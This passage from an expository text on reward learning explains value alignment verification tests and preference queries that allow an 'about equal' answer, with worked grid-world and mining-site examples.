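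A question like this is also easier to answer, because the options differ clearly in utility. In the paper's simulations, users were more likely to answer these questions correctly than questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights. However, Ellis and colleagues point out that the observer must be able to find the optimal path for any weights.

### Testing an agent without inferring its weights

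Sometimes a person only needs to know whether an agent's behaviour is good enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare the problem to designing a driving test. They call a policy π′ ε-value aligned with a person's reward function R if

V*_R(s) − V^π′_R(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

The first term is the best possible return from s under R, and the second is the return from following π′. Epsilon therefore limits regret from every starting state. Regret measured from a single starting state could fail to reflect bad behaviour in states the agent seldom reaches.

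With ε = 0, the test uses the half-space conditions that define which rewards make a policy optimal, but with strict inequalities. This excludes rewards that produce ties, including a reward of zero everywhere, because an agent with tied options might choose the one the person considers worse.

Verification can take very few questions. In one grid world, the person's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each water cell. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the method's assumptions. The first checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary cells, and the second checks that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

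Those assumptions are that the robot acts optimally for some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. Brown and colleagues call the second their biggest assumption. If the robot's reward also depends on another feature, questions about these features may not reveal it.

Without the assumption of optimality, a finite number of observed actions cannot prove exact alignment. A robot that takes the right action in some state 90 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten checks there.

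Brown and colleagues tested their methods on misaligned agents in randomly generated grid worlds. Tests based on the agent's weights, or on its preferences between runs, never passed a misaligned agent. Tests based only on what the agent would do in selected states sometimes did. The most accurate of these took its questions from a method for teaching a reward by demonstration, and only occasionally passed misaligned agents. Another used fewer questions but passed misaligned agents more often. A third, which selected states where a poor action would have serious consequences, needed a carefully chosen threshold. A low threshold improved accuracy but required many more questions, and a high one let more misaligned agents pass.

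### Two environments that test all the others

An agent that passes an alignment test in one environment may fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, provided the tester can design both and see the agent's whole policy in each.

The rewards are rescaled so that the person's worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In any other state, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. In the first environment, α is ε(1 − γ)/2 below the state's reward, so the robot should stay, while in the second it is the same amount above, so the robot should gamble.

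With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the margin is 0.05. For a state worth 0.6, the robot should stay when α is 0.55 and gamble when α is 0.65. If the robot does both, it values the state between 0.55 and 0.65. Passing this test in every state guarantees regret of at most ε.

An acceptable robot can still fail the test. Suppose the robot assigns this state a value of 0.66 and matches the person's values for all the others. It fails the second test, but the resulting loss is at most 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6, which is less than ε.

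### How accuracy changed with the tolerance

People usually cannot write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from a person's answers to preference queries. They estimate the person's reward, then discard any question whose two options differ by less than ε in estimated utility, because an agent within the tolerance might get such a close question wrong. An agent passes if it agrees with the person on all the remaining questions.

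Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulation. With simulated answers, the best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. An agent counted as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on more than 1,000 questions, after applying the same filter, so accuracy here does not refer to measured regret. The result shows that a short test can classify agents the same way as a long one.

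In a small pilot, the authors answered the questions themselves. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72 per cent when ε was about 1, then fell. At first, a larger ε removed noisy questions that aligned agents were failing. Once most aligned agents passed, removing more questions mainly let misaligned agents through. In the Deep Sea Treasure calculation, accuracy also rose and then fell as delta increased.

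The pilot is weak evidence for any particular threshold. About half the agents were meant to be aligned, so guessing would score roughly 50 per cent. Brown and colleagues decided whether each agent was aligned by judging whether one optimal run seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, because an agent whose run looks fine can still behave badly in situations the run never reaches. They also note that accuracy may be the wrong standard if passing a bad agent is worse than failing a good one, in which case a smaller ε would be better.

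Some questions were also stricter than necessary. An agent can behave optimally even if it ranks two inferior runs incorrectly, but it will fail a question about those runs. When Brown and colleagues added randomly generated questions, almost no agent passed.

### "About equal" as an answer

A person who has to choose between two nearly equal options may answer almost at random. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move its arm. If all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely, the volume removal method might lead the robot to ask the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1. The answer would cut the range in half, but nobody could see the difference between the two speeds. They also prove that showing two identical runs is an optimal question under volume removal, although the answer reveals nothing.

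Information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the observer's. A question scores well if the observer can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues also let the person answer "about equal". Their model has a minimum perceivable difference, which they write as δ. It describes the person's perception and not the observer's tolerance, so call it τ instead. If the two options have utilities U₁ and U₂, the probabilities are

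P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ + U₂ − U₁)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2τ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second).

P(second) has the same form as P(first), with the utilities exchanged. Setting τ to 0 removes the "about equal" answer and gives the usual Boltzmann model. In their main simulations τ was 1, which gives these probabilities:

| Difference in utility | Chooses the better option | Chooses the worse option | Answers "about equal" |
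|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% (first) | 27% (second) | 46% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| 4 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

This threshold is gradual, unlike the fixed just noticeable difference in the simplest version of Luce's theory. Even when the utilities are identical, the person answers "about equal" less than half the time. But allowing that answer reduces mistakes. When the utilities differ by 1, the person makes the wrong choice 12 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent under the Boltzmann model, where they have to choose.

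An answer of "about equal" can also be informative. The utilities of the North and South sites differ by 12w − 7, where w is the weight on copper. Suppose for simplicity that an owner says "about equal" exactly when two utilities differ by less than 1. That answer then places w between 0.50 and 0.67, close to the boundary between the two regions. The same answer about two roads to the North site would give no information about w, because the roads have identical return vectors and therefore equal utility at every weight.

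Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people in each of four tasks. The "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. To see where the improvement came from, they repeated the simulations but ignored every "about equal" answer. Learning was slower in three of the tasks, so the answers themselves had helped learning there. The option also helped when the observer did not know τ and had to allow for different values.

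### Results from people

Their user study did not offer the "about equal" option, so it does not test this model or show what value of τ fits real people. The study had 15 participants for the simulations of driving and of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order, without knowing which method had chosen each one.

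After each question, participants rated how easy it was and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal more often produced pairs that people could not distinguish, and the difference was statistically significant in both simulations. At the end of the simulations, participants saw one run for each method, based on what it had learned, and on average they preferred the one from information gain.

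*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared a format that included an "about equal" option with scale feedback, in which people indicate how strongly they prefer one option. People found the "about equal" format slightly but consistently easier. The two formats did not differ significantly in how well they let people express themselves or in the quality of the learned behaviour.

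In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) also tested the factory robot with people. They asked users to draw traffic rules and then choose between alternative paths. Nearly all users accepted some paths that broke their own rules. The robot's performance improved by 14 per cent on average within 20 questions, and different users' specifications became more alike. Although people accepted the revised behaviour, their true weights were unknown, so the trial could not establish whether the inferred weights were correct.

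### Judgements of similarity

Participants in the study by Bıyık and colleagues who said they could not tell two runs apart were judging how the runs looked, not whether they were equally good. An owner might see that two trucks took different roads and not care, or might miss a small difference in speed that doubles the fuel bill. An observer who wants to predict preferences should therefore not treat "these look the same" as "I like these equally".

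Judgements of similarity could still help an observer choose a metric. Suppose a person sees three trips from Deep Sea Treasure:

- treasure 112 in 13 steps;
- treasure 112 in 14 steps;
- treasure 116 in 14 steps.

The observer asks a person whether the second trip is more like the first or the third. If the person says the first, one extra step must count for less than four units of treasure. That answer rules out dividing each objective by its range, which made one step count for about 6.8 units, but it doesn't rule out ordinary Euclidean distance. The question only helps if the person judges the trips by what they reveal about the submarine's aims rather than by the shape of the route on the screen.

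### Indifference and inability to compare

A person who declines to choose may not be indifferent. An owner who has never thought about the relative value of copper and zinc, for example, might be unable to rank North and South. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* records both a tie and an unclear verdict as 0.5, although an unclear verdict doesn't necessarily imply indifference.

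We can represent an undecided owner with a range of weights instead of a single weight. Suppose the range for copper is 0.3 to 0.8, and the owner prefers one option to another only if it has higher utility for every weight in the range. This gives a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. North's utility minus South's runs from −3.4 at one end of the range to 2.6 at the other, so the owner can't rank them.

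Improving one of the options can distinguish this owner from an indifferent one. Suppose the observer adds 2 kg of copper to the North site's yield, and then another 2 kg:

| Yield at North | Utility of North minus South, w = 7/12 | Same difference, w from 0.3 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 0 | −3.4 to 2.6 |
| (10, 2) | 1.2 | −2.8 to 4.2 |
| (12, 2) | 2.3 | −2.2 to 5.8 |

An owner with a weight of exactly 7/12 is indifferent at first. If this owner notices differences in utility greater than 1, the first improvement makes them prefer North. The undecided owner agrees that each new yield is better than the last but still can't compare any of them with South.

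A single noticeable improvement does not always separate the two cases. With a fixed threshold of 1, utilities of 0 and 1.2 are noticeably different, but an option worth 0.6 seems equal to both. Two noticeable improvements in a row are enough. Together they add more than twice the threshold, so no option can be within the threshold of both the original and the final version. If the person still can't choose after the second improvement, a fixed threshold on utility does not explain their answers.

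An observer who read the undecided owner's answer as "about equal" would place the copper weight between 0.50 and 0.67, although the owner has not settled on any weight between 0.3 and 0.8. Either site is equally good for the indifferent owner, but the undecided owner loses 2.6 by choosing South if the weight turns out to be 0.8, and 3.4 by choosing North if it turns out to be 0.3. The observer can avoid confusing the two owners by offering "about equal" and "I can't compare these" as separate answers.
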